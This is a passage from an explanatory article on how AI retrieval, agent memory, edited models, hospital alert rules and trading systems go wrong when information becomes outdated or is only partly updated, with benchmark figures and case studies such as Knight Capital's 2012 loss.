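where *R* is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
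| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Given only the dates of the document and the question, the two large models made the required switch in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. Also including in the prompt when the old guidance had stopped applying raised this to between 47 and 50. The small models improved much less.

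Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply a validity period but don't reliably infer one from dates. The result for large models is strong, but they fail with dates partly because they lack information. A line from 2015 can't show that a court overruled it in 2024, so the model must have learned this in training. Llama 3.1 couldn't have, because Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, before *Loper Bright* was decided. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to work out whether March 2025 comes after June 2024. The paper's experiments on the models' internals fit this reading, since the components that contributed to the switch also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

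A publication date is therefore a weak substitute for a validity period, the span of time during which a fact is true. Databases can store a validity period with each fact, but someone has to supply the end date, often years after the author finished the document. Annual figures such as the food-aid limits are easier to handle because USDA sets the end date in advance.

### Ranking newer documents higher

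A system can also try to keep old documents away from the reader. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four best matches and gives each a new score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession.

Recency is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. Supersession is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing something and 0 otherwise.

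Suppose the index runs from 2000 to 2025, and neither of two legal documents has such language. The 2015 document has a similarity of 0.82 and a recency of 0.60, so its score is 0.41 + 0.30 = 0.71. The 2024 document has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.96, so its score is 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, and it moves ahead. But if someone uploaded the 2015 document again in 2025 and the system recorded that year, its recency would be 1 and its score 0.91, and the overruled doctrine would rank first again.

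The researchers tested the method on law and medicine with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, using one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, poisoning fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates, the results ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of about 1. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

Even with correct dates, the poisoning rate was 53 to 61 percent. This may be partly because, in an index that spans 25 years, the formula adds only 0.04 to the newer version's score when two versions are two years apart. A small difference in similarity can cancel that.

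Favoring recent documents can also make a search engine miss current information. When Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to their search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88 to 50 percent. The share with a current document also fell, from 87 to 70 percent, presumably because some pages stay correct for years without an edit.

### When the reader sees both versions

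Ranking lets many old documents through, so the answer depends heavily on how the model that reads them handles them. Ouyang and colleagues built their benchmark, HOH, by comparing monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. When a sentence had changed, one model judged whether the change was factual, and another wrote a question with the old and new answers. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook gave his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in one snapshot and the Denver Nuggets in the next. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested models on 10,000 of them.

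In one experiment, language models received a passage with the current answer and one other passage. Llama-3.1-70B got 93 percent of the questions right when the other passage was on a similar subject but didn't contain an answer, and 83 percent when it was an outdated version of the current passage. With the outdated version, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90 to 68 percent and Qwen2.5-7B from 80 to 56. The amount of text was not the cause, because Llama-3.1-70B still got 93 percent right with six irrelevant passages.

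The prompt in these tests included the current date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The order of the passages still had a large effect on accuracy, and that effect differed between models. With just the two versions, Llama-3.1-70B got 90 percent right when the newer one came first and 75 percent when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B got 42 percent right with the newer one first and 70 percent with it last. An operator who picks an order that suits one model may get worse answers after switching to another.

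*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts from Wikidata about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. Most of the benchmark covers other skills, such as calculating with dates, but one part gives the model a passage from the wrong period. Unlike HOH, it supplies no correct passage, so the model has to rely on its weights. The passage is either too old for a question about the present or too recent for a question about the past. For example, a question about the US president in July 2007 comes with a text on Donald Trump's election in 2024.

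Zhu and colleagues compared five models' answers with and without these passages. Old passages lowered the scores by about 10 percentage points on average (a relative fall of 18 percent), and newer ones by about 25 points (48 percent). Llama-3.1-70B lost only 6 points to the newer passages, but Microsoft's Phi-4 saw its score fall from 48 to 10 percent.

On both benchmarks, a passage from the wrong period makes the model's answers worse even when the right answer is available to it. Dates help but don't solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates from the newer passages, GPT-4o's score fell from 57 to 46 percent.

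EvolveBench and HOH differ on how well models notice outdated text. In EvolveBench, Zhu and colleagues find that models are better at detecting outdated passages than ones that are too new, whereas in HOH, Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 41 percent of outdated passages as outdated. Question design probably explains part of the difference. EvolveBench's questions include an exact date, which makes a mismatch easier to see, while HOH's are in the present tense. HOH also has no questions about the past, so it couldn't have revealed the larger problem found with EvolveBench, which is that newer text misleads models about earlier events.

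### Two versions of one fact in an agent's memory

An AI agent that keeps notes will eventually hold several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied this using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, and kept 468 of them for the final tests. The memory received short statements in chronological order. It might store that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. Murshed then asked which team he rides for now.

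Ordinary similarity search ranked a stale version first for 53 percent of the questions and the current one for 46 percent. This is close to a coin toss, as one would expect if similarity carries no information about age, since most of the facts had exactly two versions. Murshed tested several repairs, using Qwen2.5-14B as the reader:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Reader correct, no years shown | Reader correct, years shown | Statements stored |
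|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46% | 56% | 96% | 995 |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 93% | 33% | 96% | 995 |
| Overwrite a stored statement with similar wording | 86% | 87% | 93% | 513 |
| Overwrite a stored statement with the same full name | 97% | 98% | 98% | 467 |

Putting the newer statement first doubled the ranking score but made the reader model's answers much worse, which a developer who measured only the ranking would have missed. The older statement was still in the list, just below the newer one. Reversing the order of the same statements turned a loss of 23 points into a gain of 14, which fits the preference for later passages that HOH found in a smaller Qwen2.5 model. Another reader model, GLM-4.6, gained 7 points from the re-ranking.

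Showing the year of each statement brought every method in the table to at least 93 percent. Murshed's reader usually saw both versions and only had to pick the later year. Dates alone did little in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, where the model saw one document, whose date couldn't reveal that something newer existed. Dates therefore help a model choose between versions, but not judge a document on its own. Even for choosing, the good results come from one-sentence statements, and models did worse with the longer Wikipedia passages in HOH.

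Overwriting removes the contradiction and halves the storage, but the software first has to detect that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using short forms after the first mention, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. With this change, matching by full name put the current version first for only 17 percent of questions, down from 97 percent. Matching by similar wording fell from 86 to 51 percent. A program that linked short names to full ones by comparing their letters reached 71 percent, and 83 percent when it was also applied to the question. Asking a language model to match the statements gave 46 percent and required almost one model call per statement.

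Yadav's system also uses a rule to find replaced facts, but it doesn't delete them. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system marks the old one as no longer valid and leaves it out of ordinary searches. Ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 15 to 40 percent of cases when the reader had to answer, and the rule cut this to between 0 and 3 percent. Its searches took about 2 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 for methods that use a language model to check the results. But the test used facts in a fixed format, which suits the rule. Murshed's results with short names suggest the rule would do worse on ordinary notes.

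Overwriting a memory destroys the history. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a memory which no longer supports current decisions may still be valid as a historical record. Murshed also tested keeping old statements but marking them as invalid. When the matching was good, this was as accurate as overwriting but took about twice the storage. None of these repairs deals with other memories that depend on the changed fact, which is the problem *STALE* tests.

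Memory software that developers already use has some of these mechanisms, but they don't always take effect. In Murshed's tests on 150 facts, a package called Graphiti correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. It ranked the current version first for 35 percent of the questions, compared with 83 percent when the search used the marks. An older release of another package, Mem0, updated stored memories 149 times during the test. A newer release added 857 memories and updated none, so a developer who upgraded would have started accumulating old versions of facts.

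Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether models answer correctly once a search has found the right memory. They gave two models 74 questions with four numbered statements each, one of which was always the latest version of the fact. The prompt explained that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 percent correctly and Qwen3-14B 88 percent. All 50 wrong answers were the old value.

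On a broader set of 100 questions, raising the limit on retrieved text from about 4 statements to about 34 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45 to 32 percent, even though the retrieved text included the latest version every time.

The weak point of this study is its invented facts. The "latest" memory might state that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "obsolete" one names the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais. As Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge, a model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be drawing on its training rather than on the older memory. This probably inflates the effect but doesn't account for all of it, because HOH used real changes and Qwen2.5-7B still lost 24 points when an outdated passage replaced an irrelevant one. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that use tools. The agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of 55 difficult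 test episodes where the search had returned it.

### Why the newest document can be the wrong one

The simplest way to handle outdated documents is to always prefer the newest one. Language models already tend to favor newer documents when they rank search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, put invented publication dates on passages and asked seven models to rank them again. Every model moved passages with recent dates upward, and one passage shifted by 95 places out of 100. Because the dates were invented, any shift was a mistake, though the average was only 2 to 5 places.

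A document's date often doesn't show how old its content is. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo, and still reset the "last updated" stamp. Records can also arrive late or carry the wrong time. When Murshed scrambled the timestamps, newest-first ranking fell from 93 to 48 percent. Overwriting depends on the order of arrival rather than on timestamps. In another test, an older report arrived after the newest one for half of the facts, and overwriting by full name fell from 97 to 49 percent. In those cases the older report had replaced the correct statement, so the reader had no contradiction to notice.

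Newest-first ranking was also weakest for facts that had changed more than once, where it would have been most useful. It put the current version first for 97 percent of facts with two versions, but for only 53 percent of those with three or more. The method compared only the two best matches, which may both be old when a fact changes often.

Preferring the newest document would fail in the benefits case even if every document were dated correctly. USDA dated its memo August 21, but the new limit of $2,750 applied only from October 1. If the father had asked in September, the assistant would have told him that his $2,700 was low enough, when the limit was still $2,680. It would make the same mistake in November if he asked whether his family had qualified in September. A system that checked which limit was in effect on the date he asked about would get both answers right, provided that somebody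 had entered each limit's start and end dates correctly.

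## What happens when only part of a system is updated

Correcting a fact in one place doesn't help the parts of a system that still rely on the old one. Suppose component B relies on something about component A, such as a code, a file format or the meaning of a signal. Somebody changes A and tests that it works, but nobody updates B, because its maintainers never heard about the change or because nobody knew that B relied on A. If B crashes, someone will probably fix it quickly. It is worse if B keeps running and its output looks normal. B may be a benefits table, or a targeting database that a correction never reached, as happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

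A partly updated system can be worse than one not updated at all. In the invented benefits case, if nobody had edited the web page, the page and the assistant would both have been wrong from October 1, and anyone who compared either one with USDA's memo would have noticed. With only the page edited, the agency gives families different answers depending on where they look. A supervisor who checks only the page finds the right number and may conclude that the update is complete.

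Spot checks have the same weakness. Suppose a company runs a service on eight identical servers, and an engineer installs an update on seven of them. Each request goes to a server at random. If the engineer had missed all eight, a single test request would reveal the mistake. With only one old server, a test request misses it 7 times in 8. If a share *f* of the servers is out of date, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one to an old server is

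1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For *f* = 1/8 and *n* = 10, this is about 74 percent. The engineer's single test will probably pass, but at least one of the first ten customers will probably reach the old server. A tester sending random requests would need 23 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Checking the installed version on each of the eight servers finds it every time.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

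In 2012, updating only part of a system cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in one morning. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

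Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete. This first partial update did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

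In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so that "yes" would start the new function instead. From July 27, technicians installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed a server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

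The exchange's program opened on August 1. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the fault.

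Knight's staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly find the cause. In one attempt to stop the trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag and now started Power Peg on those servers too. The removal was another partial update, since it restored the old code but not the old meaning of the flag. The new code worked correctly and the old code was harmless as long as no order activated it, so the loss came from combining new orders with old code.

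From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Comparing the number of orders entering and leaving the router would also have exposed the fault quickly.

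Knight had made a related mistake the previous October. After a weekend test, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to one checklist and restricted the system involved, but it still had no general way to test whether its systems were using stale data. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty for the August failure, far less than the trading loss.

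### Hospital alerts that stopped appearing

A fault that sends out millions of orders is soon noticed, but one that stops a safety alert may not be, because there is also no alert when a patient doesn't need one.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid gland. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* followed patients for 18 months after they started taking it. Of those who had a thyroid test, 18 percent developed an underactive thyroid and 7 percent an overactive one. These rates may be higher than those among all patients taking the drug, because doctors tested affected patients more often, but patients taking the drug clearly need monitoring.

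*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes the failure of an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and hadn't had a test in the past year. In November 2009 somebody changed the record system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but the alert's rule still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them, but it didn't work for anyone who started the drug after the change.

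Nothing looked different for the first year, because new patients didn't yet qualify for the alert. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the software for an unrelated study and chose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, three years and three months after the code change.

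The alert appeared 23,519 times during that period. Based on the trend before and after, Wright and colleagues estimate that it should have appeared 33,293 times, so about 29 percent of the alerts were missing. Someone who checked a few of the cases that called for an alert could easily have found nothing wrong. The number of patients affected is smaller than the number of missing alerts, since the same alert can appear many times for one patient. The study doesn't report whether anyone was harmed.

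The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. They describe four malfunctions in all:

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed and the rule didn't | 3 years 3 months | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
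| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade changed how the program handled its variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Users noticed the two floods of extra alerts almost immediately. During the upgrade fault, the software suggested a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. But the two malfunctions that stopped alerts each lasted more than two years. User reports are therefore a poor way to detect missing alerts, although they were the most common way of detecting malfunctions in the same study's survey of hospital information officers.

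The lead-test case also shows why a change log needs checking against the running system. The hospital required staff to record every rule change by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule after 2006. A little-known automatic log showed edits, but a software fault had made their dates and order unrecoverable. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes, where they found two new conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, with no values filled in. The software treated each condition as false, so the alert could never appear. Someone later removed both conditions, again without recording it.

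Automatic updates can cause the opposite problem, when a change reaches a rule that can't handle it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled how patients take a drug, for example by mouth or as eye drops. In one, an alert suggested treatment for smokers who weren't taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of these drugs included everything containing varenicline, which was reasonable when varenicline came only as a pill for quitting smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The hospital's software automatically added the spray to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers discovered the error after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

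Most of the other eight cases seem to be design errors rather than failed updates. For example, several hospitals had alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients, but the alerts didn't appear for patients who used beta-blocker eye drops for glaucoma, because the rules had never distinguished drops from pills. The varenicline case differs because the list was correct until a new product arrived. Updating the list automatically didn't help because the assumption that everyone taking varenicline wanted to stop smoking had become outdated.

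Automated tests can catch some of these faults. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes tests written at a Texas medical centre that compare an alert's stored settings with the intended ones. The full set made 6,126 comparisons in under three minutes, so a hospital could run it every night. Such a test would probably have caught the unintended conditions in the lead rule. It could easily have missed the amiodarone fault, because the rule's settings hadn't changed and a test that expected code 40 would have kept passing. Catching that fault requires a test with a fictional patient who starts amiodarone under whatever code the hospital currently uses. Basit and colleagues showed that their method is practical but didn't measure whether it reduces errors over time.

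### What these cases say about frequency

The nine medication cases can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers selected them to fit the topic and the study doesn't report how many rules they came from. The cases do show that these failures happen at different hospitals and with different software. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns at several organisations, including problems after updates to codes.

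The survey in the 2016 study is only slightly more informative. Of 29 information officers, 27 (93 percent) had seen at least one malfunction, and 18 had seen one that involved changes to codes or data fields. But the respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people who had dealt with a malfunction were probably more likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that the Boston hospital wasn't unique, but the 93 percent figure shouldn't be applied to hospitals in general.

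The closest thing to a malfunction rate comes from *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017), which covers 226 alerts over five years at a hospital in Oregon, a total of 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert active for one month). One researcher looked through graphs of how often each alert had appeared and picked out 21 suspicious patterns. Four turned out to be malfunctions and eight had other explanations. The team couldn't explain the remaining nine, partly because the software overwrote the old version of a rule when someone edited it.

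A hospital with 200 alerts accumulates 2,400 alert-months a year. At the Oregon rate, it would have 2,400 × 4 / 8,300, or about 1.2 confirmed malfunctions a year, rising to 3.8 if all nine unexplained patterns were malfunctions too. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the method finds only faults that visibly change the number of alerts and would miss a rule that had been wrong from the start. It also covered only alerts still in use. But four cases from one hospital are a small basis for any estimate.

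In at least two of the four malfunctions, part of the system changed but the alert's rule did not. One alert depended on a dummy entry for the blood thinner enoxaparin, which doctors saw when they searched for the drug. During routine maintenance, staff replaced it on the search list with the real entry, and the alert almost stopped firing. Another alert applied only to a particular cancer clinic and stopped firing after the hospital closed that department in its software. The software's departments are mainly for billing and scheduling, so one can close without any visible change in the clinic. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before the study.

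### Changing one fact inside a language model

Language models have a version of the same problem. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed *knowledge editing*, which changes a single fact in the weights of a trained model. If a footballer moves to a club in another country, a good edit would change his team and the league he plays in but not his nationality.

Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat parts of the model as a kind of lookup table. A layer multiplies a vector *k*, which represents the footballer, by a weight matrix *W*. The result, *Wk*, helps determine what the model says about him. The method first finds a vector *v*\* that would make the model name the new team. It then adds a matrix Δ to the weights, chosen so that (*W* + Δ)*k* = *v*\*. The simplest choice is

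Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

For any other vector *k*′, this edit changes the layer's output by

(*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*k*′) / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

The change is large when *k*′ points in nearly the same direction as *k* and zero when the two are at right angles. Such an edit therefore affects facts whose vectors are similar to the edited fact's, whether or not they depend on it. It can alter the player's stored nationality and still leave his old league in place. Actual methods add safeguards, but they must deal with the same difficulty.

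Researchers call these side effects *ripple effects*. RippleEdits, an early benchmark with about 5,000 edits, tests whether an edit also changes the facts that depend on it and leaves unrelated facts intact. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change the weights averaged less than 50 percent on this benchmark, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark, uses questions that combine several facts. For example, after an edit changes who the British prime minister is, a question might be who the prime minister is married to.

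Newer methods do better but are still unreliable. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used RippleEdits to test five methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, the edits changed 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but also disturbed 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. The second figure probably understates the damage, since it counts facts that the model already got wrong as undisturbed. One method, AlphaEdit, had the second-best score for carrying changes through and the worst for leaving other facts unchanged.

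The 62.5 percent may also overstate how well the methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9 percent of the questions about consequences in its RippleEdits test set, the answer appears word for word in the edit. A model can get these right by repeating the new name. If the share was the same in the test by Huang and colleagues, and the methods answered all such questions correctly, they got only about 45 percent of the others right.

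Huang and colleagues also propose a method that plans changes to related facts together and rejects risky edits before they alter the model's weights. It improved both kinds of score by at least 7 percent. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out which other facts an edit should change. Both approaches need to identify the consequences in advance, which is harder for a real change in the law than for a change in which league a footballer plays in.

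Most of this evidence comes from small or old models, such as GPT-J from 2021, so we can infer little from it about how well anyone could edit a leading model today. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a little evidence from models that fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. Among successful edits, one model correctly answered a third of the questions about logical consequences and another answered half, but these figures are based on only nine and eight edits, respectively.

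A partial update can be easy to miss. If a model has been edited to change a footballer's team, someone who asks which team he plays for gets the new answer and may assume that the edit worked. The model may still give outdated answers to later questions about his league or teammates.

### When one memory depends on another

The notes in an agent's memory can also depend on each other. *STALE*, a benchmark of 400 scenarios with three questions each, calls this problem "cascading invalidation". In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and asks about gear. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan the user's commute around a bicycle.

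The benchmark separates cases in which new information concerns the same fact from cases like this one, in which it concerns a different fact that the old one depends on. Each scenario has three kinds of question:

- A *direct question* asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A *loaded question* assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day.
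- A *request for advice* mentions neither fact, such as a request for this week's commuting plan.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses for five systems. The first number in each pair is for changes to the same fact, and the second is for changes to a fact it depends on.

| System | Direct question | Loaded question | Request for advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
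| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory package | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |

Gemini had the best overall score of the existing systems. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted the outdated premise in most of the loaded questions. That is worrying because people who believe something outdated tend to build it into their questions. The father in the benefits case might ask what other help is available "since we don't qualify for SNAP". All these models now have successors, which may do better.

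LightMem often failed even though it had stored the new information. When a new message arrived, LightMem's search found the corresponding old memory in 60.5 percent of cases. LightMem then judged that only 3.3 percent of those memories needed an update. In the remaining cases, both versions stayed in memory with nothing to mark the old one as outdated.

The same researchers built CUPMem, a system that checks old memories whenever new information arrives. It looks for memories that the new information directly replaces and for memories in related areas of the user's life, then marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7 to 68 percent, and its scores on loaded questions rose from zero to 78 and 75. It did less well on requests for advice, scoring 32 and 43, below Gemini without any memory software.

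Some scenarios require bold guesses. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in a boot in relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could just be travelling. Every scenario contains an outdated memory, so a system that distrusted all old memories would lose no points for it. The scores show that assistants miss many changes, but they don't measure how often a more suspicious assistant would discard true memories.

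### Recording the reasons for a belief

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each belief alongside the belief itself. If a reason fails, the program can find everything that rested on it. In the benefits case, it would work like this:

1. The system knows that the income limit is $2,680 and that the family has $2,700. It concludes that the family doesn't qualify and records both facts as the reason.
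2. On October 1, someone withdraws the old limit and enters $2,750.
3. The system finds the conclusion that relied on the old limit and checks whether it has another valid reason. If it doesn't, the system withdraws the conclusion.
4. The system repeats this check for anything that rested on the conclusion, such as advice not to apply.

Checking whether a conclusion has another reason to support it keeps the system from withdrawing it unnecessarily. If the family also failed a separate condition, it still wouldn't qualify. Withdrawing the conclusion that the family doesn't qualify also doesn't establish that it does, so the system still has to compare $2,700 with the new limit before it can tell the father that he qualifies.

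A record of this kind could have caught the amiodarone fault. If the hospital had recorded that its thyroid alert relied on code 40, changing the code would have flagged the alert for review. Wright and colleagues recommend tools that do this for changes to medical codes. But somebody has to record the dependencies and keep them current. The Oregon hospital already had a system for warning analysts when a change in one area might affect another. Staff maintained it by hand, and Kassakian and colleagues still found malfunctions caused by such changes.

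*PACMI* applies Doyle's idea to the memory of AI agents. It stores memories as a network, with links showing which ones support or use others. Suppose an agent has noted that Hotel X has rooms on January 10. This supports a claim that Hotel X suits the trip, and the agent used that claim to decide to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the invalidation proceeds in steps:

1. A language model compares the news with the stored memories and finds that it replaces the note about available rooms. The system marks that note *superseded*.
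2. The system follows the "supports" link to the claim that the hotel suits the trip and marks it *needs verification*.
3. It follows the "used by" link to the decision and marks it *historical only*, so the agent can still report what it once decided.
4. Memories with no link to the old note stay *active*, even if their wording is similar.

The search favours active memories unless the question is about the past. A separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question. If it finds one, it gives the model that writes the answer both the old fact and the current one.

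The researchers tested this with 300 questions about 100 invented cases. PACMI made 3 errors, while the best existing method made 29. Most of the benefit came from checking assumptions. On the 100 questions with a false assumption, the system made 3 errors with the check and 50 without it.

The evidence for the cascade itself is weaker. When the researchers switched off the steps that follow links to dependent memories, total errors rose from 3 to 11. If the cascade had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.0574). The test cases were also too small for the cascade to matter much. Each had only six old memories, and the answering model could see up to five items, so it usually saw the new fact even without the cascade.

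A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied the links between memories. A real agent would have to work out from its own notes that a restaurant recommendation depends on which city the user lives in. If it missed that link, the cascade would not reach the recommendation. The researchers leave this problem open and propose testing how performance falls as the links become less accurate.

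### The cost of invalidating too much

A system can avoid stale conclusions by discarding everything a change might have affected, but then it loses information that is still correct. In belief revision research, the principle of *minimal change* requires giving up as little as possible when new information arrives. By that standard, PACMI's procedure may be too aggressive. If two links lead to the same memory, the memory gets the more severe label, and the published procedure has no step to check whether it has other support. A claim with two independent sources would therefore need verification if either one changed, whereas Doyle's system would keep the claim.

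*PACMI* also tested having a language model rewrite old memories instead of labelling them. This method made no errors on 100 questions about the present, but it got only 42 of 100 questions about the past right because it had erased many of the earlier facts.

Checking everything that depends on a change can also take a lot of work. If three items depend on each item, a change that spreads through four levels affects 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 items. Kassakian and colleagues think it unrealistic to retest every alert after each change elsewhere in the hospital's software, because such changes are too frequent. They also tried a statistical method for spotting unusual alert patterns automatically. It could handle 19 of the patterns an expert had picked out and found 18 of them, but it also flagged 44 other alerts. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may stop taking the warnings seriously.

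Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Checking an item is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the item is outdated, *L* is the loss from using it if it is, and *c* is the cost of the check. If a caseworker's check costs the agency $5 and a wrongful refusal costs a family $500 in benefits, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an outdated answer is above 1 percent. For a restaurant suggestion that could waste $20, the same check is worthwhile only when that chance is above 25 percent.

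There is little evidence on how well current systems strike this balance. STALE has no scenarios in which the old memory is still valid. PACMI's cases include unrelated memories that should stay active, and PACMI kept all of them active. But none of the cases includes a memory that is linked to a changed fact and remains true for another reason. A system that follows links is most likely to deactivate a valid memory in that situation.

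## How AI services change without telling their users

Suppose the benefits agency tests its assistant on 200 questions in September, and the assistant passes. In November the company that hosts the language model replaces it with a newer one under the same name. The test result on file is now for a different system. The agency's knowledge of its own assistant is out of date, and nobody there can correct it because nobody there knows about the change.

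### What can change behind one name

An endpoint's answers depend on more than the model's weights. Many providers offer dated model versions, but a dated version keeps only some of the factors behind those answers constant.

| What can change | Effect on the answers | Does a dated model version fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can change facts, tone and refusals | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
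| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to save memory slightly shifts the model's probabilities | Only if the provider treats precision as part of the version |
| Serving software and chips | The same calculation can give slightly different results | No |
| Routing | Some requests may go to a faulty or differently configured server | No |
| Standing instructions | Tone, length and permitted subjects can change | No, but customers who build on the model directly can write their own |
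| Default settings | The model may, for example, reason for less time before answering | Only for settings that the customer specifies |
| Filters | The service may block different questions or answers | No |
| Search tools | The model reads different documents | No |

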